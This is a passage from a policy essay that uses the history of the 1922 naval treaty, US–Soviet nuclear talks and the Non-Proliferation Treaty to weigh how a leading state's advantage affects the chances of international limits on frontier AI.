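The same trend had first pushed Britain toward building more. In the winter of 1920–21, the government reluctantly concluded that it would have to compete with both the United States and Japan. A freeze became a real alternative only when the United States, the leader in shipbuilding power, offered one, and Hughes did so early enough to preserve roughly the balance of 1921. If he had waited until 1928, Britain would have been agreeing to permanent inferiority, which is closer to what a trailing state in AI fears from a freeze today.

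Waiting even one year would have made the deal harder to reach. Maurer estimates that by then at least seven more of the American ships would have been over half finished. The dispute over the *Mutsu* had already shown how hard it was to give up a ship that was nearly complete.

Britain, the declining state in Powell's terms, also had to trust the Americans to keep to an early deal. This was easier because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The treaty had no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it started a replacement ship and how large the ship would be. The treaty would run until at least the end of 1936, and a government had to give two years' notice to end it.

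An AI agreement might leave governments less time to react. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period because a country outside the agreement might be able to build a frontier data centre in that time.

### Reading Japan's instructions

The United States and Japan argued hardest over the ratio. Japan wanted 7 tons of capital ships for every 10 American tons, and Hughes offered 6. Under the final limits, the difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size. American plans for a war with Japan called for sending the fleet across the Pacific, which required considerable superiority. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's at 10 to 7 and 67 percent stronger at 10 to 6.

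Hughes knew how far Japan would compromise because a small, secret bureau in New York had been reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams since 1920. The codebreaker Herbert Yardley ran the bureau for the State and War Departments. The US Army's *Military Intelligence* reports that his staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

On 28 November 1921 the Japanese government sent Katō a telegram telling him to avoid a clash with Britain and especially with America, and authorising him to accept a ratio of 6 to 10 if pressed. Yardley's bureau had translated the telegram by 2 December, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a US government history. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan accepted the ratio about a week later.

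Without the telegram, Hughes would have had to choose between a modest demand and a bolder one that might wreck the talks. Because he knew what it said, he could insist on a 10:6 ratio without much fear that Japan would walk out. That made a breakdown less likely and got the United States better terms.

The telegram's effect is easy to exaggerate. Hughes had asked for 6 from the start, and Tokyo had already decided that it could give way when he learned of the telegram. He might have got the same result by holding firm without it. At most, the codebreakers probably stopped him from settling between 6 and 7. Yardley described the episode in a 1931 book, which gave Japanese opponents of the ratio another grievance.

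### The promise not to fortify the Pacific

Japan received a concession on Pacific bases in return for accepting the lower ratio. In Article XIX the United States promised not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones in most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Britain accepted the same restriction for Hong Kong and its Pacific islands east of a line that left it free to build a base at Singapore. Japan agreed not to fortify several of its island groups, including Formosa and the Kuriles.

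A navy without strong bases near Japan would struggle to attack it, at least early in a war. Maurer concludes that the clause gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The United States and Britain gave up little by accepting it, since neither wanted to pay for the bases. Apart from the ship limits, the United States also gained Britain's agreement to replace its Japanese alliance with a broader treaty that included the Americans.

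### How the limits ended

The treaty pushed some of the competition into cruisers and submarines. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927, but they and Japan agreed in London in 1930 to limit all the main types of warship. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the ban on replacement capital ships through 1936.

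Japanese admirals had wanted 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, which they hoped would make up for their weakness in battleships. They got about 60 percent in heavy cruisers, about 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted these terms over the objections of the Naval General Staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

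In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria. By 1934 Japan was demanding naval equality, and on 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It walked out of another London conference in January 1936 when the other powers refused equality, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship far larger than the treaty had allowed.

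Historians disagree about how much the ratio was to blame. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, emphasises the revolt against it among naval officers, led by Katō Kanji. As the delegation's chief naval expert in 1921, Katō opposed the ratio at the conference, and he fought it for years afterwards. Maurer puts more weight on politics. In his account, the rise of Chinese nationalism alarmed the Japanese military, and the fighting in China and the Great Depression then radicalised politics in Tokyo. No treaty that limited Japan's fleet could accommodate the expansion its leaders now wanted. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May argues that the wider order of the 1920s depended on the American economy and collapsed when that economy failed.

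Political change in Japan better explains its later rejection of the ratio. Japanese governments accepted unequal ratios in both 1922 and 1930, and the second treaty gave Japan better terms than the first. By 1934 the government wanted full equality, so even the 7-to-10 ratio Japan had sought in 1921 would no longer have been enough. Japan had also not become strong enough to win a naval arms race. Yamamoto, who had warned that it lacked the power for one, was among the negotiators the government sent to London in 1934 to demand an end to the ratio.

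The ratio made the treaty easier to attack in Japan, because it was a simple public number that ranked the country below Britain and the United States. A higher ratio for Japan might have strengthened the officers who supported naval limits, but it is very unlikely to have kept the army out of Manchuria.

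## American–Soviet nuclear talks at three sizes of American lead: 1946, 1963 and 1972

The Washington conference shows what one leading state obtained with one kind of lead. American–Soviet nuclear diplomacy comes closer to a comparison of leads of different sizes, because the same two states negotiated over the same weapon at three points when the gap between them differed greatly.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | Result of the talks |
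|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | Monopoly | None |
| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 | About 7 to 1 | A ban on most nuclear tests |
| 1972 | 27,912 | 14,478 | About 2 to 1 | Limits on missile launchers and missile defences |

The 1946 figure comes from declassified Department of Energy records. The others are older estimates that CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reposted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Official American totals published since then are slightly lower. Our World in Data, which publishes a current version of such estimates in *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026), warns that the exact numbers are secret and that warheads vary widely in destructive power.

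The totals also understate the American lead in 1963, because they include thousands of short-range weapons. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* counts about 7,100 American warheads for long-range missiles and bombers that year. The Soviet Union could have delivered only a few hundred warheads to the United States.

### 1946: who would give up what first

The American plan for controlling the bomb began as a technical study. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal to design a system of international control. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, a member of the board, supplied many of the ideas. Their report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, so that no country would own bombs or the plants that could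 make them.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch added penalties for violators. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after governments had agreed on an adequate control system, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for breaking the rules. The authority would then receive full information about how to produce atomic energy.

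The control system would come into force in stages. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them, which meant sending foreign surveyors into the Soviet Union. It would take over production plants later and might begin research on weapons later still. The consultants left most of this timetable for governments to negotiate.

The United States would also release its knowledge gradually. Acheson's covering letter, in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), suggested at least four steps. Negotiators would get enough theory to understand the proposals, and the authority would get practical knowledge in each field as it started work there. Information about building bombs could wait until the authority began its own weapons research.

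In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants explain why the order of the transition suited the United States. The existing plants would stay on American soil throughout, so if the plan broke down, the United States would be in a "favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons.

If the plan had broken down after the first stage, the Soviet Union would already have shown foreigners where its uranium was and, assuming it kept the rules, stopped its own work on a bomb. The United States would have disclosed some theory but still had its bombs, the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the laboratory at Los Alamos and the people who knew how to run them.

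Even if the plan had succeeded, the United States would have kept some of this advantage for years. American engineers would still have known how to build bombs after the nine existing ones were dismantled. Soviet scientists had never built one, and under the plan only the authority could lawfully do research on atomic explosives. The consultants expected the knowledge to spread eventually, as an international staff learned the work.

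The Soviet Union also had no date for American disarmament. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, describes how Soviet negotiators kept asking when the United States would give up its bombs. The commission's majority replied that this should happen once safeguards clearly protected every country, and wanted the commission to decide when each stage was complete. In December 1946, ten members voted for the commission's first report and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow would therefore have depended on a body that usually sided with Washington to decide when the United States had to disarm.

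The penalties raised the same difficulty. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for violations of the atomic agreement because the response window, the time other states have to react to a breakout before it is too late, would be short. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant belonging to the authority might need a year or less.

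Losing the veto would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States, which had more friends on the Security Council and, until the plan's last stage, the only atomic bombs. The United States had insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter a year earlier. Removing the veto also had doubtful practical value. Lilienthal's group thought that a violation by a major state would probably mean war, and no voting rule could oblige a great power to fight. The group saw the plan as a warning system and unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties.

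Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the steps in the opposite order on 19 June. His draft convention would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own law. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to check compliance, and a system of control would follow.

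Giving up its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories would have put the risk on the United States. It had already sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union kept large forces. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, argued that giving up the nuclear monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until others could no longer arm.

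Either order exposed the state that moved first. Smaller, matched steps might have helped, but the most important American concession, information about making bombs, was hard to divide. It would help a rival permanently, even if the rest of the plan collapsed.

The monopoly therefore strongly shaped the American terms, but it is less clear that it caused the talks to fail. Both governments expected it to be temporary. Bush and his colleague James Conant expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the consultants thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* records that Gromyko told the commission the secret would inevitably spread. The Soviet Union's alternative to an agreement was to finish its own bomb, and this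 looked better each year.

By August 1945 Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In late 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, partly because the Soviet position looked weak without one. But the Soviet Union still wanted atomic weapons banned first, and it would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. If he was right, a fairer sequence of steps would have made the American offer harder to criticise but would not have produced a treaty.

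The talks dragged on until November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

### 1963: a test ban that left the arsenals alone

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as their radioactive debris did not cross a border. Any member could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

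Washington debated at length whether the treaty would preserve the American lead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that it would. Underground tests were slower and more expensive, and the United States had much more experience with them. He argued that confining the Soviet Union to such tests would slow its progress and prolong American superiority.

The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, thought the treaty would do the opposite. The Soviet Union had conducted a huge series of tests in 1961 and 1962, including an explosion of about 50 megatons, far larger than any American one. Teller feared that Soviet scientists had learned things about very large explosions and missile defence that the United States could discover only by testing in the atmosphere. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, also opposed the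 treaty.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, supported the treaty on condition that the country ran an active programme of underground tests, funded its weapons laboratories well, improved its equipment for detecting Soviet tests and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. President Kennedy agreed, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

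McNamara and Teller disagreed about the facts, but both judged the treaty by what it would do to the American lead. The United States consented because it believed it would stay ahead. The Soviet Union could not have accepted a treaty that locked in that lead by fixing the ratio of weapons. This treaty set no limit on weapons, which left the Soviet Union free to catch up. On the estimates above, the Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1963 and 1972.

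The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had other reasons to sign. His scientists had just finished their largest series of tests, the arms race was straining the Soviet budget, and he was quarrelling with China. Fallout worried people in both countries. Each side could detect most of the prohibited tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

A complete test ban failed over inspections. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year. The United States lowered its demand to seven, and neither side compromised further.

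The American lead may have contributed to this failure. Khrushchev thought inspectors would spy, and a state with few long-range missiles had much to lose if its rival learned where they were. But even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, a complete test ban might still have failed, because the Joint Chiefs opposed it and Kennedy could not be sure that the Senate would accept it.

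France and China refused to sign even the limited treaty. France had tested its first bomb only in 1960 and did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, and China had not yet tested a bomb at all. President Charles de Gaulle would not let the superpowers decide what France could develop, and the Chinese government called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the superpowers' monopoly. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

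France and China, which refused to join the treaty, were much further behind the United States than the Soviet Union was. Their refusal had other causes too, since dozens of states with no nuclear weapons soon joined. France and China meant to build arsenals, and banning the easiest kind of test would have made this harder. The Soviet Union had already done the atmospheric tests it most needed. A state's objection to a limit depends on what it still plans to do as well as on how far behind it is.

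In January 1964, a few months after the test ban, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of long-range bombers and missiles. The Soviet Union, which had accepted the test ban, rejected the freeze. The American lead had hardly changed in those months, but a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent and required inspectors to confirm it.

### 1972: unequal launchers and equal defences

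By the late 1960s the United States had stopped adding missile launchers, while the Soviet Union was adding more than 200 land-based ones a year. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow.

The first was the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, mainly silos on land and tubes on submarines, for five years.

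| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| On submarines at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Total on land and submarines | 1,710 | About 2,358 |

The agreement stopped construction of new land-based launchers but did not state the land-based totals. The Soviet figure is an American estimate. Either side could reach its higher submarine limit only by retiring older launchers, so the overall totals would not rise.

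The agreement allowed the United States 27 percent fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, but several American advantages outside the agreement made up for this. The United States had about three times as many long-range bombers, and its aircraft in Europe could reach Soviet territory. Britain and France had nuclear missiles of their own. American submarines were quieter, and American missiles were generally more accurate. The United States had also begun to deploy missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, which the Soviet Union did not test until 1973.

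The United States also gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because it had no plans to build more launchers during those five years. Without a freeze, the Soviet lead in launchers, which was already growing, would probably have grown further. The United States was well ahead in warheads, however, so each government could tell its own generals that the agreement protected an advantage.

Many American politicians still disliked the 1972 totals, which, like Japan's naval ratio, were visible and easy to attack. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974, at Vladivostok, the two governments agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers each as the basis for the next treaty.

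The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences against missiles. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one near a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The reasoning was that a state that could block a weakened counterattack might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would respond to any large defence by building more missiles.

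The negotiations that led to this treaty give the leverage argument some support. In 1967 the Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow, and the United States had deployed none. When Johnson and McNamara proposed limits that year, Premier Alexei Kosygin objected to restricting a defensive weapon. In 1969 the Senate approved an American system, Safeguard, by a single vote. Soviet negotiators then became keen to limit defences, and for a time they wanted a treaty that covered nothing else. They had reason to fear American technology, and the Nixon administration used that fear to obtain the launcher freeze as well. But both governments also increasingly doubted that they could build effective defences at a cost they could afford, so the American programme was probably only part of the reason the Soviet position changed.

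The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty outlasted the Cold War. Like the test ban, it allowed a state to withdraw after extraordinary events, and it required six months' notice. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and the Bush administration wanted defences against missiles from smaller states.

### Did agreement require parity?

The 1963 treaty shows that the superpowers did not have to be equals to agree on a significant restriction. The United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union at the time. The two countries had also agreed that June to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. However, the American nuclear monopoly had produced no agreement, and serious limits on weapons came only after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up.

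The talks support a narrower claim, that the trailing state would not limit the size of its arsenal until it was close to parity. This fits both the Soviet rejection of the 1964 freeze and the agreement of 1972. It is not a general law, since Japan accepted a naval limit in 1922 that was 60 percent of the American one. Parity in 1972 was also only approximate. The Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States but about half as many warheads. Each state could destroy the other whatever the exact count, and this probably did more than equal numbers to make a freeze tolerable.

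Satellites were probably the most important other change between these dates. In 1946 and 1964 the United States wanted inspectors inside the Soviet Union. By 1972 satellites could count silos and watch submarines under construction, and both agreements relied on such methods and prohibited interference with them. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads hidden inside each missile. The record is not enough to tell whether better satellites alone would have made the 1964 freeze possible, or whether the Soviet Union would have rejected it anyway as long as it was so far behind.

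The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also came between the first talks and the test ban. Finke notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Since shared danger widens the bargaining range, the crisis may have made an agreement possible in 1963 despite the American lead. The Soviet leaders also differed. Stalin had decided to build a bomb whatever the diplomats said, Khrushchev had been through the missile crisis, and Brezhnev wanted recognition as Nixon's equal.

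Three cases with at least as many differences between them are too few to estimate how much a larger lead lowers the chance of agreement. The 1963 test ban does refute the claim that a far stronger state and its rival can never agree, because one counterexample is enough. The failure of 1946 doesn't show that every negotiation under a monopoly must fail, since it was a single case and the Soviet leader was already set on having the bomb.

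These cases also provide very little evidence about a widening gap, because the American lead was shrinking in relative terms at all three dates. In 1946 both sides expected the monopoly to end. The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from about eight to one in 1962 to about six to one in 1964, and it was still falling in 1972. A Soviet government that expected to catch up could accept a treaty while behind, provided the treaty let it keep building. A trailing state that expected to fall further behind would have less use for the freedom to build and more reason to want a treaty that also limited the leader.

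## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between unequal states

The Soviet Union would not limit its arsenal until it had nearly caught up with the United States, but in the mid-1960s it helped the Americans write a much stricter limit for other states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to do without them. It has 191 members, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). It is the leading example of a nonproliferation bargain, in which states that have a capability keep it and the others forgo it in return for benefits. There was no veil of uncertainty to make agreement easier, because every government could see whom the treaty favoured.

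### What the two classes of state exchanged

UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. A state that built a bomb later can join only by giving it up. Any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can block an amendment.

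| Articles | States with nuclear weapons | States without them |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over weapons or help others make them | Must not make or acquire weapons |
| III | Owe no inspections | Accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | Share peaceful technology if they are able to | May develop nuclear energy and receive help with it |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith toward disarmament | Have the same duty |

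The United States and the Soviet Union first had to agree with each other. The U.S. Department of State's history of the negotiations, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, describes a three-year dispute over an American plan for a nuclear force shared among NATO allies. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The two governments settled the main terms in private talks in late 1966 and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty still let the United States keep its own weapons on allied soil.

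States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, because American and Soviet industries would not face the same burden. In response, the United States offered in December 1967 to let the agency inspect its nuclear facilities too, except those with direct significance for national security. The offer did not require the United States to give up any weapons, but it addressed part of the complaint.

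The main benefit the treaty offered was peaceful nuclear technology, which carried a risk because reactors produce plutonium. Estimates at the time suggested that by 1985 the world's reactors would make enough for 15 to 20 bombs a day.

The nuclear states' promise to disarm was much weaker than the other states' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline, numerical targets or penalties. The non-nuclear states' obligations began early and inspectors could check them, whereas the nuclear states only had to negotiate. The Soviet Union had rejected a plan with a similar sequence of obligations in 1946, when it was building its own bomb and no one could stop it.

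The states without nuclear weapons kept some leverage because the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote how long it should continue. When that conference met in 1995, many developing countries feared that a permanent treaty would let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals for good. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, recounts that Canada gathered at least 90 signatures for indefinite extension, more than half the members. The supporters could have won a vote, but they wanted consensus and made promises to get it.

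*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) lists the terms on which the members extended the treaty permanently. They agreed to finish negotiating a complete test ban by September 1996, to negotiate a treaty on the material for nuclear bombs, and to review progress every five years. They also endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute estimates that as many as a third of the members might have refused permanent extension without such concessions.

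Once the treaty was permanent, the trailing states could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The test ban has never taken effect, and governments have not concluded the treaty on bomb material. Still, the disarmament promise was partly fulfilled. The world had more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the reduction came from American and Russian decisions and from treaties between the two countries, the last of which expired in February 2026.

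The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement. The immediate cause in 2026 was a dispute between the United States and Iran over wording that faulted Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. But the treaty remains in force, and a failed review does not release its non-nuclear members from their commitment not to build nuclear weapons.

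### Why most trailing states accepted

Most of the states that gave up nuclear weapons were worried about their neighbours, not competing with the superpowers. Sweden, Italy or Egypt could avoid an expensive regional arms race if it and its neighbours all stayed without nuclear weapons. The treaty preserved a huge gap between these states and the United States but kept the gaps among them small.

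That reassurance depended on someone stopping the states that wanted a bomb anyway. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model how this worked in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the NPT had to be both a grand bargain that most states joined willingly, as some scholars see it, and a cartel that the superpowers enforced, as others do.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose 50 states could build a bomb, forcing one of them to comply takes 1 unit of effort, and stopping the spread is worth 8 units to each superpower. If 10 states need forcing, neither superpower would do it alone, but they would split the work at 5 units each. If all 50 need forcing, each superpower's share rises to 25 units, and enforcement collapses. Enforcement therefore depends on enough states complying willingly, and it reassures those states that their neighbours will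 stay unarmed.

The superpowers also had to cooperate because each feared restraining its own allies while its rival armed others. Coe and Vaynman find support for their model in the treaty negotiations and in data on how the superpowers treated states that stayed out or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

One explanation for the superpowers' cooperation on the treaty is that both had trouble with newly armed allies, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in a review collected by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*. He argues that the United States had become vulnerable as the Soviet Union neared strategic parity, so Washington began to value preventing war above sharing weapons with its allies. He adds that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany. If Nuti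 is right, the narrowing gap between the two superpowers helped them impose a permanent disadvantage on other states. The American arsenal was still much larger in 1968, so shared vulnerability probably mattered more than equal numbers, as it did again in 1972.

Allies needed security guarantees as well as assurances about their neighbours, and the United States used those guarantees as leverage. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. It arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened the alliance and the financing of South Korean power reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plant the following year.

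Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but kept working toward a bomb. American pressure stopped some of this work in the 1970s. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected with evidence that the work had continued, and the United States made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

Both governments depended on American protection, so they had much to lose by refusing. This is good evidence for the leverage argument when the weaker state is an ally, but less so when it is a rival with no alliance to lose. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) note in *The End of Inhibition* that the United States also coerced adversaries, but they think American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American and Israeli forces have bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and by May 2026 Iran had still not let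 inspectors into those the United States bombed in June 2025.

### Why India and China objected

India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty would have made India's nuclear gap with China, a hostile neighbour, permanent. Indian diplomats asked the superpowers for protection but did not get a guarantee they trusted. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored a resolution requiring the UN Security Council to act immediately in response to nuclear aggression. Three years later, Beijing took over China's seat on the council and could veto any such action.

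India also objected on principle. It argued that the treaty stopped new states from arming while existing arsenals grew, subjected only the weaker states to inspections, and barred them from conducting even peaceful nuclear explosions. Many governments shared these complaints and still signed, so India's rivalry with China probably explains more of its refusal than principle does.

China's refusal to join was odder, because the treaty recognised its right to keep its weapons. Beijing denounced the NPT as a superpower plot to preserve a monopoly and stayed out until March 1992. By then it had a hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles, and joining did not require it to give up either.

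The 1996 test ban repeated the pattern. India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954, but in 1996 it blocked consensus on the text in Geneva because it wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also complained that advanced states could still improve their weapons using laboratories and computers. The text required India's ratification before the ban could take effect, which Indian officials considered an attempt to coerce them. China had denounced the 1963 test ban before carrying out its own first test, but it signed the 1996 ban two months after what it said would be its last test. India had tested only once, in 1974, so a ban would have left it with very little test data.

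These refusals weakened the regime considerably. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which led exporters to tighten their rules. By 1983 the US State Department had concluded that China was helping Pakistan develop nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. In 2005, the United States proposed expanding civilian nuclear trade with India. Kimball and Rydell note that many suppliers later ignored their own rule that customers without recognised nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India obtained much of what Article IV offered members, despite having stayed outside the treaty and built a bomb. However, the refusals did not start the wider rush to build nuclear weapons that many had feared in the 1960s.

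### Three possible regimes for AI

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses the NPT as one of several models for governing military AI. Under its "NPT+", a small club of powers would have the most advanced systems and try to keep them from everyone else. Members would agree on norms of use, and outsiders would get access to the benefits, for example by using a model over the internet without possessing it.

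A verification-based regime would limit the leading powers too. Inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for other states to stop it. An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI under a single joint body, as the American proposals of 1946 would have done for nuclear technology.

| Regime | What it needs | Likely effect of a wide gap between leading powers |
|---|---|---|
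| NPT+ | Cooperation within the club and benefits for outsiders | Small, if the trailing power is a member |
| Verification-based limits | Detection of cheating before it changes the balance of power | Harder to agree, because the leader gives up more |
| International monopoly | Control of chips or a head start nobody can match | Easier to sustain if the leader joins, but harder for others to trust |

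Emery-Xu and colleagues think that powerful states accept nonproliferation most readily because it protects their position. Cheating is also less tempting, since the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power less than the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept a version of the veil argument for verified limits, which may be easiest to agree on before any country pulls too far ahead.

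They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1922 naval treaty comes close, but it left navies free to compete in other types of ships and in aircraft, so it does not contradict this finding.

Under NPT+, the club's members can keep racing each other, a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. Nuclear powers eventually had less incentive to race, because once a state could retaliate after any attack, another thousand warheads added little. If a more capable AI system always brings a further advantage, the club may limit how many states race without slowing those that do.

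### China as joint guardian or as target

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies nonproliferation mainly to terrorists and other rogue actors. It recommends that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track material for nuclear bombs, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. The authors expect the great powers to restrain one another separately, by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Their nonproliferation policy therefore doesn't require the United States and China to accept equal limits.

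The American government stated a similar aim in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up an AI protocol, in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* also quotes Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

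In this version China is a joint guardian, as the Soviet Union was in 1968. Both governments would keep their own systems, so a power gap between them should be only a modest obstacle to agreement. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a closer precedent than the NPT. It requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The council adopted it unanimously, and it did not require the five nuclear powers to give up any weapons.

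Joint guardianship requires China to be close enough behind the United States for its help to matter. Finke puts the gap at about seven months. If an American company withholds a dangerous model, and a Chinese company reaches the same level seven months later and publishes the weights, the American decision has delayed public access by only seven months. Beijing would have to restrain its own developers, some of which have built their reputations on publishing weights, and Washington would have to restrain American developers that publish theirs. Each government would also need evidence that the other was enforcing the rules. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that great-power rivalry is already eroding the nuclear regime that superpower cooperation supported.

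In the other version, the United States and its partners would keep the most advanced AI and try to stop China from getting it, mainly through chip export controls. They could do this without China's consent, so it may not involve an agreement with China. They would need other suppliers to cooperate, and the controls would work only as long as China could not replace what was withheld. A wide American lead in chips makes replacement harder.

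This policy could become a treaty only if China agreed to forgo what it can nearly build already. The United States has no alliance with China that it could threaten, as it had with South Korea. The nuclear record is discouraging. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping China's bomb programme, and Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its bomb the next year, and the NPT's cut-off date later qualified it as a nuclear-weapon state. States negotiating an AI treaty with a similar date would also have to choose which states to recognise.

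The two versions also interfere with each other. China has less reason to guard American models for Washington while Washington is trying to keep China behind. The United States has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal its technology, so it has reason to doubt China as a guardian.

### Where AI differs from uranium

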